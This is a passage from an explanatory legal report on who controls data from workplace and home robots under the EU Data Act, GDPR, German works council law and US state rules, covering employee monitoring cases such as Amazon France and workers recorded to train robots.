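| Weights of the trained model | Very unlikely | Training produces them, not the robot's use | Whether weights can ever count as the robot's data |

The Data Act covers raw data and data processed only enough to be understandable, such as a position in metres. It excludes information the holder derives through further investment, particularly with complex proprietary algorithms. The Act clearly covers readings from the robot's joints, along with the timestamps and units the warehouse needs to interpret them.

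The law's coverage of video is less certain because it excludes "content", a category intended for films, music and similar material. The European Commission distinguishes cameras that take pictures for people to look at from cameras that work as sensors. It considers images from a car's emergency-braking system covered, and a humanoid's cameras serve a similar purpose. The video would not become a creative work just because remote operators also watch it, though the maker might argue that this makes it content. The Commission's answers are neither binding nor its official position, so a court could disagree.

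The video also shows the warehouse's employees. The warehouse needs a legal basis under the GDPR to receive images of them, and the Data Act does not supply one. The maker can solve this by blurring people before it hands over the video.

CMS thinks a fully processed 3D map is usually excluded. The preamble supports this view, since one of its examples of derived data is sensor fusion, in which proprietary software combines several sensors' readings. A maker that uses standard open-source mapping software would have a weaker case for excluding the map, because the software is not proprietary. Either way, the warehouse can ask for the scans and pay someone else to turn them into a map.

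A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its output. The Data Act defines data broadly enough that weights might count, but the user's right to data covers only data generated by the robot's use, and weights normally come from training on a server with recordings from many customers. CMS considers it very unlikely that weights fall under the law but says the question remains open. A robot that adjusted its own model while working in a warehouse would be a harder case, since its work would directly change the weights.

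The warehouse could therefore probably take its readings and video to another repair company, but it could not take the skills the maker's model had learned from them.

Users cannot obtain images that the robot discards at once, because the Data Act does not require makers to store extra data. This is good for privacy, but it also gives makers a way to avoid sharing data, because a robot could process video internally and send only the results to the maker. The European Commission suggests, but does not require, that makers of products able to transmit data consider ways to give users the raw data too, such as secure temporary storage.

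### When the maker can refuse

A maker cannot refuse a request merely because the data contain trade secrets. It must identify the secrets and agree with the warehouse on protective measures, such as a confidentiality agreement. If they cannot agree, or if the warehouse breaks the agreement, the maker can withhold those data.

If the warehouse has taken the protective measures, the maker can refuse only in exceptional circumstances. It must show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage, give its reasons in writing and notify the national authority. The warehouse can complain to that authority or go to court. If the maker agrees, the two sides can also use a certified dispute settlement body, which must decide within 90 days. Enforcement is still new. Germany's implementing law took effect only this year, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

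The EU's Digital Omnibus package would make it easier to refuse to share data on trade-secret grounds. The law firm Greenberg Traurig expects the European Commission's proposal to lower the threshold for refusal significantly. Member states disagreed about this part of the Data Act, and the Council of the EU had to ask their ambassadors for guidance. Cornelißen reports that Germany still thinks the Council's position protects trade secrets too weakly. A draft opinion for a committee of the European Parliament (2026) would instead keep refusal as a last resort, after the parties have tried safeguards. None of these changes is law yet.

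### The contract a maker needs before it trains

Under Article 4(13) of the Data Act, a data holder may use non-personal data only on the basis of a contract with the user. Makers therefore cannot collect whatever non-personal data their robots send and decide later how to use it, as many would like to. CMS applies the rule to maintenance, product improvement and model training, and advises makers to get an explicit data licence from each customer.

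The licence can be broad. According to the preamble, a contract may let the maker use the data to improve its products or develop new ones, if it makes these purposes clear. The licence may be part of the maker's standard terms, but unfair terms that one business imposes on another are not binding. The maker needs the user's informed agreement to change the contract later.

This rule also limits what makers gain by removing people from recordings. A clip of a robot lifting a crate beside a worker contains personal data about the worker and non-personal data about the crate. If the maker removes every trace of the worker, the GDPR no longer applies, but the maker still needs the warehouse's contractual permission to train on the rest. A private buyer is also a user, so the maker needs the buyer's contractual permission to train on a home robot's anonymised video.

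To help companies write these contracts, the European Commission published optional draft terms with its *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access* (2025). One set is for data holders that want to use the user's data, according to Taylor Wessing. The law firm Slaughter and May finds that companies have made limited use of the Data Act's sharing arrangements so far, possibly because the contracts are complex.

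### Whether one customer's data can improve a competitor's robots

If the Rotterdam robots learn to handle slippery plastic wrapping, the maker's next fleet-wide update could give a rival warehouse the same skill.

EU law allows the maker to train robots on a customer's data if the contract does. But the maker may not use the data to derive insights about the customer's finances, assets or production methods that could undermine the customer's market position. Using the data to improve a robot's grip reveals nothing about the Rotterdam warehouse's business, whereas a report on how many parcels it ships before Christmas would. A packing method that the warehouse invented is a harder case, because robots trained on it might reproduce it for a competitor. The warehouse should exclude data about such methods from the licence, since it would struggle to prove afterwards where the model learned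 them.

Customers who request data may not use it to develop a competing product, or share it with anyone else for that purpose. The warehouse therefore cannot give its recordings to another humanoid company to train a rival robot. It could probably give them to a company that writes better control software for the robots the warehouse already leases, because the Data Act does not prohibit using the data to develop new services. If that company later built its own humanoid, it could not use the recordings to develop the robot.

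According to the preamble, the ban on using the data to develop competing products protects makers' incentive to invest. The ban also favours makers that already have large fleets, because they can learn from all their customers' recordings, while a newcomer cannot use the Data Act to get those recordings from the customers.

A large customer can still bargain over training rights, because recordings of physical work are scarce. CMS cites Shift, a start-up that cleans flats in New York for free in exchange for recordings of the work. The Data Act's preamble expressly leaves businesses free to accept compensation for limiting their rights to use or share data.

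### What American contracts allow

The United States has no general equivalent of the Data Act, and state repair laws mostly concern parts, tools and manuals. Who gets a robot's data and who may train on them therefore depends largely on the contract. In *The AI-Driven Evolution of Robotics* (2026), the law firm Seyfarth identifies data ownership as an issue for companies' lawyers. The firm recommends that customers negotiate the right to audit the vendor and approve its subcontractors.

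Mothusi Pahl, an infrastructure consultant, writes in *The Robot Is Not the Problem* (Innovation & Infrastructure Review) that many service agreements require customers to let the maker train its models on the robot's data as a condition of deployment. Data from an inspection robot in a West Texas pipeline, for instance, might improve the models of robots in Alberta. Pahl quotes no contracts, and few are public, so it is hard to tell how common such clauses are, but makers clearly have an incentive to include them.

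Pahl advises customers to insist on owning everything the robot records at their site, not just the inspection report or other product they ordered. Pahl also advises them to require the maker to get a specific, time-limited and revocable licence before it uses those recordings to improve robots elsewhere.

A contract that says the customer owns the robot's data gives the customer a clear claim against the maker, even though "ownership" describes the general law badly. But a contract normally binds only the companies that signed it, so if the maker passes a copy of the data to another company, the customer may have to rely on trade secret law to stop that company from using it.

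Boston Dynamics gives customers some control over the data that Spot, its four-legged inspection robot, collects. The company's *Spot Privacy Notice*, last updated in January 2026, sets different rules for three kinds of data.

| | Service logs | Performance metrics | Data in the Orbit cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Raw sensor data, sometimes with images and sound | Distance walked, falls, faults and basic map information | Inspection images, videos, site maps and operating history |
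| Who decides whether to send them | The customer, each time or through automatic uploads | The customer on Enterprise robots, but Explorer robots must send them | The customer, by using the cloud service |
| Can the customer inspect what it sends? | No | Yes | Yes, through Orbit |
| How long Boston Dynamics stores them | Six months, or longer if it needs them for service or improvements | As long as it needs them for improvements | Until ten days after the account closes, at most |

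Other makers could usefully copy how Boston Dynamics handles images and sound. Customers can switch off image logging and choose whether to send logs to the company, which warns them to send only material they are comfortable having its engineers see or hear.

Boston Dynamics uses service logs both to solve customers' problems and to improve its products, so someone who sends a log to get a fault fixed has no separate way to refuse the second use. The company's notice does not specify whether product improvement includes training models.

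Boston Dynamics does not let customers inspect service logs because the logs contain details of its Spot robot's internal systems. A European customer could challenge this under the Data Act, which would normally require the company to protect the secret parts of the logs and provide the raw sensor data. The customer might not need the logs, though, if it can get the same readings directly from the robot.

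### When a maker is sold or fails

A data licence can outlast the company that negotiated it. iRobot listed assets and liabilities of between $100 million and $500 million each in its bankruptcy filing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025). On 23 January, iRobot (2026) announced that Picea, its lender and manufacturer, had acquired all of its equity.

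Picea bought iRobot itself, so the company did not have to sell its customer data separately. Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, had promised in 2022 that the company would not sell customers' personal information, according to The Robot Report. A takeover can put a new owner in charge of the data without breaking such a promise.

The restructured iRobot should remain bound by its earlier privacy promises. Under the court plan, its continuing contracts stayed in force unless it specifically rejected them, according to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*. The law firm McCarter & English advises checking any new use of the data against iRobot's existing privacy notices. The FTC's action against Gateway Learning suggests that iRobot could not simply rewrite those notices and apply the new terms to old recordings.

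iRobot also created a subsidiary, iRobot Safe, to protect American customers' data from its foreign owner. US citizens make up its independent board, and it has its own data security officer. These are stronger safeguards than a promise in a press release, but iRobot did not explain whether customers could enforce them or whether they cover images it had already used for training. For customers outside the United States, it referred only to "other controls".

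American law gives consumers more protection when a bankrupt company sells their data as a separate asset. If its privacy policy prohibits the transfer, the company generally needs a court's approval, and an independent ombudsman advises the court. A court appointed one in the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe. The rule covers only consumers' personal information, so it would not protect the force readings from a warehouse's robots.

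In the EU, a failed robot maker could not freely sell the non-personal readings its robots took in a warehouse, because the Data Act prohibits data holders from giving non-personal product data to third parties except to fulfil their contract with the user. The maker could probably sell its trained model more easily, because the weights are unlikely to count as product data. A buyer might therefore benefit from the warehouse's recordings without receiving them.

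Customers can also lose their robots' functions when a maker closes. Fortune (2025) reported that, in the worst case, Roombas should still work but without the app or cloud connection. In December 2024, the maker of Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children, announced that it was closing and that the robot would stop working without the company's servers.

The right to request data is of little use once a company has shut down its servers. A warehouse should therefore export its data regularly while the maker is still in business. Its contract should also require the maker to return or delete the recordings if it closes, and state whether a new owner may keep training on them.

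## Robots that record employees

A warehouse that collects a robot's position and force readings also collects a record of the person working beside it. According to CMS, data from mobile robots inevitably map employees' routes and cycle times (how long each person takes to do a repeated task). An employer that buys a robot to move boxes can therefore also use its data to monitor staff.

### How a box-moving robot times a worker

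Suppose a mobile robot brings goods to one packer at Station 12. It offers her an item, notes when the weight leaves its tray, and offers the next item once its camera finds the bench clear. Engineers use the times to plan the robot's routes. Five entries from an invented log might look like this:

| Item | Packer takes it | Bench is clear | Packing time | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
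| A | 10:00:00 | 10:00:48 | 48 seconds | She takes the next item after 4 seconds |
| B | 10:00:52 | 10:01:44 | 52 seconds | She takes the next item after 5 seconds |
| C | 10:01:49 | 10:02:39 | 50 seconds | She takes the next item after 11 minutes 30 seconds |
| D | 10:14:09 | 10:14:59 | 50 seconds | She takes the next item after 4 seconds |
| E | 10:15:03 | 10:15:33 | 30 seconds | The robot brings the parcel back for repacking |

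The packer takes about 50 seconds to pack a normal item and about four more to pick up the next, or roughly 66 items an hour. She paused once for eleven and a half minutes, and she apparently packed item E badly. At 66 items an hour, a seven-hour shift produces about 460 timed items, and twenty shifts produce more than 9,000. If nine parcels from one shift are returned, her error rate for that shift is about 2%.

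The log does not name the packer, but the staff rota shows who was at Station 12, so the log is personal data. According to Innovation & Infrastructure Review, the data a robot gathers includes the people it detects and the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi signatures of nearby devices, whatever task the contract names. The signature of the packer's phone could link records of her shifts even without the rota. Seyfarth, which advises American employers, warns that workplace robots may process employee identifiers, locations and behavioural analytics.

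These figures are precise but easy to misread. During the long gap, the packer may have been in the toilet, helping a colleague or waiting for someone to restart the robot. Item E may have come back because another worker had picked the wrong product. To judge her work fairly, a manager would need information that the robot did not collect.

### Why employees' consent rarely counts in Europe

European regulators accept consent from employees, including nannies, only in exceptional cases where refusing has no bad consequences. An employer therefore usually can't rely on a consent form to record its workers. A packer who refused to let the robot record her would probably have to leave Station 12, so her signature would be weak evidence that she agreed freely.

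Consent can be valid when a robot's feature is truly optional. Under German law, an employee may consent freely if she gains a legal or economic advantage, or if she and her employer want the same thing. For example, a robot could offer to recognise her voice instead of making her type commands. She would have a real choice if the keypad worked just as well and nobody recorded who preferred it.

For most recording, the employer needs a legal ground that depends on necessity, such as needing the data for the employment contract, a legal duty or its legitimate interests. The employer must justify each use separately. A robot needs a packer's position to avoid hitting her, and the route planner needs to know how long robots wait at packing stations. Neither use requires the average wait at her own station on Tuesday, since the planner could use a combined figure for twenty stations.

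Article 88 of the GDPR lets countries make more specific rules for employees' data, either by law or through collective agreements. These rules must protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, with particular attention to transparency, data transfers within a corporate group and monitoring systems. An employer and its works council, the body that staff elect to represent them, can use a collective agreement to govern a robot fleet. CMS advises them to specify the purposes of the recording, limits on analysis, access rights and deletion.

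Employers and works councils cannot agree to less protection than the GDPR provides. CMS's *EuGH* describes a German employer that sent employees' pay details, social security numbers and tax numbers to its parent company, although its works agreement did not cover those data. In December 2024, the Court of Justice held in that case (C-65/23) that a works agreement must comply with the GDPR as a whole. Courts can fully review whether the processing is necessary. A works council therefore could not make an unnecessary ranking of packers lawful by signing an agreement that allows it.

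The employer will usually also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks completed before the robots start work. The GDPR requires one when a use of data is likely to put people at high risk. Regulators' guidance lists several signs of high risk, and three of them apply to a humanoid with cameras in a warehouse: systematic monitoring, new technology, and people in a dependent position, which includes employees.

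In the assessment, the employer must explain why it needs the data and how it will reduce the risks. Where appropriate, it must also ask employees or their representatives for their views. At Station 12, the employer might find that route planning works just as well with waiting times rounded to the nearest minute. Rounding would hide the difference between a four-second and a five-second pause, but would still reveal the long gap.

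### Whether Germany's section 26 still works

German employers long relied on section 26(1) of the Federal Data Protection Act, which permits the use of employees' data when necessary to hire, employ or dismiss them. A CMS guide still named section 26 as a legal basis for robots in July 2026, but this part of the guide looks out of date.

In March 2023, the Court of Justice considered an almost identical rule from the state of Hesse (case C-34/21). It held that a national rule is not "more specific" under Article 88 if it merely repeats the GDPR's own conditions, and indicated that the Hessian rule probably failed this test. Schmidt reports in *Datenschutz und Betriebsverfassung* (2026) that Germany's Federal Labour Court then reached the same conclusion about section 26(1), because the section lacks the protective measures that Article 88 requires. The German parliament's research service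 (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) agrees in *Datenschutzrechtliche Zulässigkeit von Angaben zum Migrationshintergrund in Auswahlverfahren im öffentlichen Dienst* (2026), citing a further labour court judgment from May 2025.

Parts of section 26 still apply. Schmidt explains that the section can support the use of data that a works council needs for its legal duties. According to the research service, most legal writers think the rules on employees' consent also remain valid, although a few disagree.

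An employer with robots should therefore rely directly on the GDPR's general grounds. The result may not change much, because those grounds also require necessity and usually a balancing of interests. But an employer that cites only section 26(1) in its privacy notice gives employees the wrong legal basis.

A new statute could settle the matter. The German government included an employee data protection act in its programme of May 2025, according to Schubert (2026). A year later, a Bavarian employers' association was still lobbying against such an act (Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages, *Verhinderung eines eigenständigen Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetzes*, 2026). The association considers it unnecessary because, in its view, existing laws already protect employees. Germany does not appear to have passed the act since.

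### What a German works council can block

Works councils have a stronger right under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, which gives them a say over the introduction and use of technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts read "designed" broadly, so a device counts if it is objectively capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. CMS concludes that a robot with cameras and other sensors typically qualifies.

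The employer must reach an agreement with the works council before it introduces the robots. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The works council can ask a court to stop an employer that introduces them without an agreement. According to Schmidt, the works council can negotiate over which personal data the system processes, for what purposes, who may see the data and what analyses the employer may run. At Station 12, it could accept the route log but forbid reports on individual packers.

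In *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2024), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) held that the works council had a say in the use of headsets that let managers listen to conversations among staff, even though the system stored nothing. By the same reasoning, an employer needs the works council's agreement to use a robot whose live video a supervisor can watch from the office, even if the robot discards every image.

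Betriebs-Berater (2024) notes that under the headset ruling, the right usually does not apply if nobody can connect the data with individual employees. It might not cover a robot that reported only the total number of parcels from a large hall, but it would cover the Station 12 log. SHRM's *Germany* adds that the local works council lost the headset case. The company had introduced the system everywhere and ran it centrally, so the right belonged to the general works council, which represents employees across sites. That council would likely also hold the right for a robot fleet that one head office manages.

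The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) has also limited what an employer and a works council can impose on staff. In *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2017), it struck down an arrangement for "workload statistics" that permanently recorded, stored and analysed employees' individual work steps throughout their working hours. The court treated this as a serious intrusion into their personality rights. A robot log that times 460 items a shift looks very similar, especially if the packer does nothing else all day.

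Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants section 87(1) no. 6 to cover only data that employers actually use for monitoring. Employers reasonably object that almost any device with software can now record what someone does, and that negotiating over each one takes time. But if a works council had to wait for the first misuse, it would be negotiating after the robots had stored months of data. Exempting systems that technically cannot report on individuals would address the objection with less risk.

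The right has no effect in most German workplaces because they have no works council. Schmidt also criticises the penalties for employers who break data protection rules, because fines under the Works Constitution Act apply only after a repeated violation and are too low to deter anyone.

An employee can lose her job over an unlawful recording. In June 2026, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to use evidence that a party had obtained in breach of the GDPR, according to datenrecht.ch's *EuGH Rs. C-484/24 i.S. NTH Haustechnik*. A labour court could therefore consider a robot's video of a packer stealing, even if the robot should have deleted it. The employer might be fined for the recording and still win the dismissal case.

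### Amazon's scanners in French warehouses

No European regulator appears to have fined an employer over a humanoid's recordings. The closest case concerns the handheld scanners that workers in Amazon's French warehouses used to record each item they stored, picked or packed. After press reports and complaints from employees, the CNIL inspected the company's offices and two warehouses in November 2019. In December 2023, it fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, about 3% of Amazon's turnover in France according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Employee monitoring lessons from CNIL's EUR 32M fine against Amazon France Logistique* (2024).

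CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) accepts that Amazon needed precise, real-time data to run its warehouses. The regulator objected to three indicators that measured workers' speed and pauses, and to the company keeping all data and statistics on every worker for 31 days. Supervisors could use live data and weekly totals to help or reassign someone. They did not need every detail of the past month for that, or for weekly assessments and training.

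The CNIL also found breaches in how Amazon informed people about data collection and secured its video software. Until April 2020, Amazon did not make sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before the scanners collected their data. It also gave employees and visitors too little information about video surveillance. The video software had a weak password, and several people shared one account, which made it hard to trace who had done what.

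Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. On 23 December 2025, the court cut the fine to €15 million, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. Enforcement Tracker's *AMAZON FRANCE LOGISTIQUE* lists the same amount. The court overturned the CNIL's findings on all three indicators but agreed that Amazon had kept the data for too long.

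| Practice | CNIL, 2023 | Council of State, 2025 | Equivalent at Station 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun": flags an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last one | Unlawful, because it tracks work to the second | Lawful, because it finds likely errors and sets no work speed | Time between two items |
| "Idle time": flags a scanner unused for more than ten minutes | Unlawful, because workers might have to justify each pause | Lawful, because it ignores short pauses | The gap of eleven and a half minutes |
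| "Latency under ten minutes": flags gaps of one to ten minutes | Unlawful, for the same reason | Lawful, because it applies only around scheduled breaks | A late return from lunch |
| Keeping all indicators for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful, because Amazon did not show that it needed them | More than 9,000 timed items a month |

The CNIL and the court disagreed partly because they understood the indicators differently. The CNIL described "latency" as any short interruption, but the court found that Amazon measured it only immediately before and after scheduled breaks. Amazon did not contest the findings about temporary workers, video notices and passwords. The court also upheld the order to publish the penalty and called the excessive storage "serious negligence".

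The appeal ruling helps employers who can show that they look only for specific, unusual events, but it helps much less with a robot that records every four-second pause and stores it in case it becomes useful. An employer could bring the Station 12 log closer to what the court accepted by reporting only gaps of more than ten minutes and deleting the other times at the end of the shift. French judgments do not bind courts elsewhere, but they interpret the same GDPR.

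### Monitoring guidance in the UK and the rule in China

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. It covers cameras, productivity tools and all kinds of tracking, so it applies to robots that managers use to watch staff. Under the guidance, employers should choose the least intrusive method that serves a defined purpose, tell workers about it in plain terms and collect only the data they need. The ICO also warns that relying on workers' consent is usually unsuitable because of the imbalance of power between them and their employer.

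Under guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), employers should carry out an impact assessment for high-risk monitoring. They should also ask workers or their representatives for their views, unless they have a good reason not to. But British workers have no general equivalent of the German works council's right to block a device. In a survey the ICO published with the guidance, 70% of respondents said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive.

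In February 2024, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff at 38 leisure centres. The ICO found that the company had not shown why ID cards or fobs were inadequate and had not offered staff a clear alternative. A warehouse that let robots identify packers by their faces would likewise have to show why scanning a badge was not enough.

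In China, an employer does not necessarily need consent to record employees. The Personal Information Protection Law lets it process data necessary for managing staff under lawfully adopted workplace rules and collective contracts. This provision could cover a robot's safety sensing and perhaps some performance data. Employers would find it harder to use the provision to justify selling or sharing recordings unrelated to managing staff.

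### When the AI Act applies to a workplace robot

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their faces or voices. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons, and breaches can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban would cover a robot that inferred from a packer's expression that she was frustrated and then reported it or slowed down in response.

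A robot that stops when it sees a hand near its gripper does not infer an emotion. Nor does one that detects physical fatigue, because tiredness and pain are not emotions under the Act. The European Commission reads the safety exception narrowly and does not accept general monitoring of stress levels. A shop might lawfully use a robot to read customers' moods, but the ban would apply if the robot also analysed the sales assistants.

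Other rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or traits, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. A robot that only carries boxes is not high-risk on this ground, even though it records the packer. It becomes high-risk if its fleet software ranks packers or sends difficult items to the people who have handled them fastest.

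These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Act omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Employers will then have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The duties will start on 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component in certain regulated products.

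Whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply depends largely on what the maker intended, which leaves a gap. A maker can sell its software for route planning and leave each warehouse to export the log to a spreadsheet. An ordinary spreadsheet that calculates averages is not AI, so the high-risk rules would not cover it, although the GDPR would. If an employer instead repurposed the robot's AI system to evaluate staff, the employer could take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

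Until December 2027, workers depend mainly on the GDPR. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, so an employer generally may not dismiss a packer based on a robot's log without meaningful human involvement.

### What American employers may record

No general federal law prevents an American employer from filming people at work. The federal Wiretap Act applies only to a robot's microphones, and an employer can often get the required consent by having employees sign a handbook. The Act also has an exception for listening in on business calls with telephone equipment, but a robot's microphone does not obviously qualify.

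State laws on electronic monitoring mostly require notice. Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor telephone calls, email or internet use to give new employees written notice and have them acknowledge it. Penalties are $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. The law probably doesn't cover a robot that times a packer, because the robot isn't monitoring communications or internet use.

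Connecticut's older law fits robots better because it covers information about employees' activities that an employer collects on its premises by any means other than direct observation, and it expressly mentions cameras. The employer must normally give written notice beforehand. Even with notice, an employee in either state cannot refuse the monitoring and keep her job.

California prohibits employers from recording staff in toilets, locker rooms and changing rooms without a court order, so an employer could break the law by using a robot with a camera to clean them. In Illinois, an employer whose robot scans faces has to follow the state's biometric law.

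Large warehouses in California and New York must disclose work quotas in writing, and workers can ask for data on their own speed. In California, they can ask if they believe a quota has kept them from taking a break or violated a safety rule. An employer that uses the Station 12 log to enforce a quota would probably have to show the packer her figures.

California also gives employees the strongest general privacy rights. Since January 2023, its Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of businesses large enough to fall under it. These employees can ask to see, correct or delete their data, with some exceptions. The packer could therefore request the log even if her employer had no quota.

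New rules from California's privacy agency apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as pay, work assignments, promotion and dismissal. From 1 January 2027, employers that already use such technology must explain it to workers before using it for these decisions and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The rules do not apply if a manager understands the robot's report, considers other information and has the authority to disregard the report. It is therefore important to check whether managers ever disregard these reports.

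Employers in California must also assess the privacy risks of using automated processing to infer workers' performance from systematic observation. They have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that began before the rules took effect in January 2026. Separate state civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, prohibit discriminatory automated decisions in employment and require companies to keep the related data for four years. A company with warehouses in Lyon and Los Angeles may therefore have to delete packers' scores quickly in France but keep them for four years in California.

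### Robots and union activity

American labour law protects employees who organise or discuss their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not spy on this activity or create the impression that they are doing so. An employer does not break the law merely because a passing robot records a group of workers talking about pay. It would run a serious risk if it then searched the recordings to find out who was there, or sent the robot past the group again.

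A union may also be able to bargain over the robots. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces federal labour law, held that an employer had to bargain before installing hidden cameras at work. A robot's cameras are visible, but workers may not know that the robot stores data on how fast they work. This right is weaker than a German works council's because an employer can usually act alone once negotiations reach a genuine deadlock.

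In October 2022, the Board's general counsel proposed a stricter approach, in which the Board would presume monitoring unlawful if, taken as a whole, it tended to discourage reasonable employees from organising. The Board never adopted the proposal, and a new acting general counsel withdrew it in February 2025.

### Bills that did not become law

State legislators have tried to regulate workplace monitoring more directly. California's "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 7, would have required employers to give notice of automated decision systems and barred them from relying solely on such systems to discipline or dismiss people. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He considered its notice requirements too broad and pointed to the privacy agency's new rules. Another California bill, AB 1221, addressed workplace surveillance tools, including those that recognise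 faces, gaits or emotions. It stalled in committee that year.

Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) follows selected bills in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia. On 3 August 2026, it listed no enacted bills on employment and companies' internal use of AI. New York's AI Consumer Protection Act, which would have regulated high-risk decision systems in employment and other fields, had failed. California's legislature had four weeks left in its session, so it could still pass bills.

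SB 7 would have helped the packer only after an employer used her data in an automated decision. AB 1221 addressed the problem more directly because it covered the tools that collect the data. But an employer could argue that a robot bought to move boxes is not a surveillance tool. The German test avoids that argument because it depends on what a device can do.

### Whether safety justifies keeping the data

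Employers have a good reason to let robots sense people, because they have a legal duty to protect staff and a humanoid that could not see a packer might crush her hand. CMS considers sensing for safety easy to justify where people and robots work side by side. It sees complications only when an employer wants to use the same data for analysis or training.

As with guests in a home, safety justifies using images to detect the packer and slow the robot down, but not storing every image afterwards. Employers do have safety reasons to keep some data. If the robot hits the packer, engineers need to know whether a sensor failed or the software misjudged the distance. She may also need the recording to prove that she did nothing wrong. A clip that the robot saves automatically when it makes an emergency stop serves both purposes. Storing footage of the whole shift in case something happens is much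 harder to defend, as the German dashcam ruling suggests.

Near misses are also worth studying. If robots often brake sharply at the same corner, the warehouse should move a shelf or lower the speed limit there. The analyst needs the place, the time and the distance between robot and person, but rarely needs to know who the person was.

An employer could also argue that pace is a safety matter, because people who work too fast or too long have more accidents. This argument has some merit, and a warehouse that found its packers speeding up before each injury ought to act. But it could learn this from figures for the whole team and then lower its targets. Ranking packers by name might increase the danger by encouraging the slowest to hurry.

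In the Amazon case, the CNIL and the Council of State both accepted that the company had legitimate reasons to collect detailed data, but found that it had kept too much for too long. An employer who cites safety would likewise have to explain how each stored item makes someone safer.

CMS recommends separate data paths for safety functions and for analysis. In the warehouse, the braking system could use full-resolution images and then discard them, while the route planner would receive only rounded waiting times. Supervisors would then have no individual records to open, and the works council could check the system's settings instead of relying on a promise about how managers will behave.

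## Workers whose movements teach the robots

Rules against excessive monitoring do not determine who may use a worker's skill to train robots or what she gets in return. A robot maker can use a packer's movements for training without knowing who she is or how fast she works, and an employer could delete every packing time its robots record but keep the video of her hands.

### How companies record skilled work

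At the Lotte Hotel in Seoul, about ten members of the food and beverage team strap cameras to their heads, chests and hands for RLWRLD, a start-up that builds AI for robots. *This South Korean hotel worker is training a robot* (Kim, 2026) describes one of them, David Park, who folds napkins and wipes glasses for the cameras about once a month. RLWRLD's engineers then repeat the tasks in motion-tracking gloves to capture joint angles and force. RLWRLD also records warehouse staff at the logistics firm CJ and shop staff at Lawson, a Japanese convenience store chain. Lotte hopes to have robots cleaning rooms by 2029 and plans to rent robots to other businesses, so it could profit from its employees' skill beyond its own hotels. Kim does not mention any extra pay for the recordings.

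Employees who correct a robot on the job also produce training data. When a warehouse worker guides the arm of a robot that has dropped a box, the robot logs her correction, and its maker can train on it if the maker's contract with the warehouse allows. She is not a party to that contract, and the EU's Data Act gives the user's rights to the warehouse rather than to her.

Remote operators generate training data with every command. In 2023, 1X called the staff who did this work Android Operators. They designed new tasks, demonstrated them, and trained and deployed the models themselves. Their work was closer to a technician's job than to piecework. 1X does not appear to have published their pay or what their contracts say about the data.

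In China, demonstrating tasks to robots has become a full-time job. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026) reports more than 40 state-funded training centres, about two dozen of them fully operational. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports at least 30 by the end of 2025. The largest, in Beijing, covers 10,000 square metres and contains full-scale copies of 16 work settings, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). Each robot there has its own trainer, and the centre's general manager, Zhu Kai, says that even one basic skill takes thousands of sets of data. A 20-year-old student who works part-time at a centre run by a Shanghai start-up called the job "a fine gig, though it's a bit boring".

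Filming people at work is cheaper because it needs no robot. The online retailer JD.com wants to collect 10 million hours of training data over two years and eventually involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 outsiders, Rest of World reported in June 2026. If they all contributed equally, each would record about 17 hours. Others do it as regular work. Gao Bo, a mother in her fifties in Shandong province, films herself doing chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan ($3) an hour. At her rate, JD.com's 10 million hours would cost about $30 million.

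Factories are also selling data recorded from their workers. Two data vendors in Guangdong told Rest of World that they work with dozens of electronics and packaging factories, whose workers wear head cameras and wrist sensors. One vendor, Carson Lin, pays the factories for the data and tells the owners that trained robots will one day work there. Rest of World does not report any payment to the workers.

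Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons in the Indian city of Karur six days a week for $90 a month, or roughly 40 cents an hour. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that she had been told to wear a camera three times and learned why only when the journalist told her. Objectways, a company in the same city, collects this kind of footage and sells it to AI developers. Some people in India sign up to wear cameras for hourly pay, but DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of factory workers wear them.

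### Free cleaning from Shift

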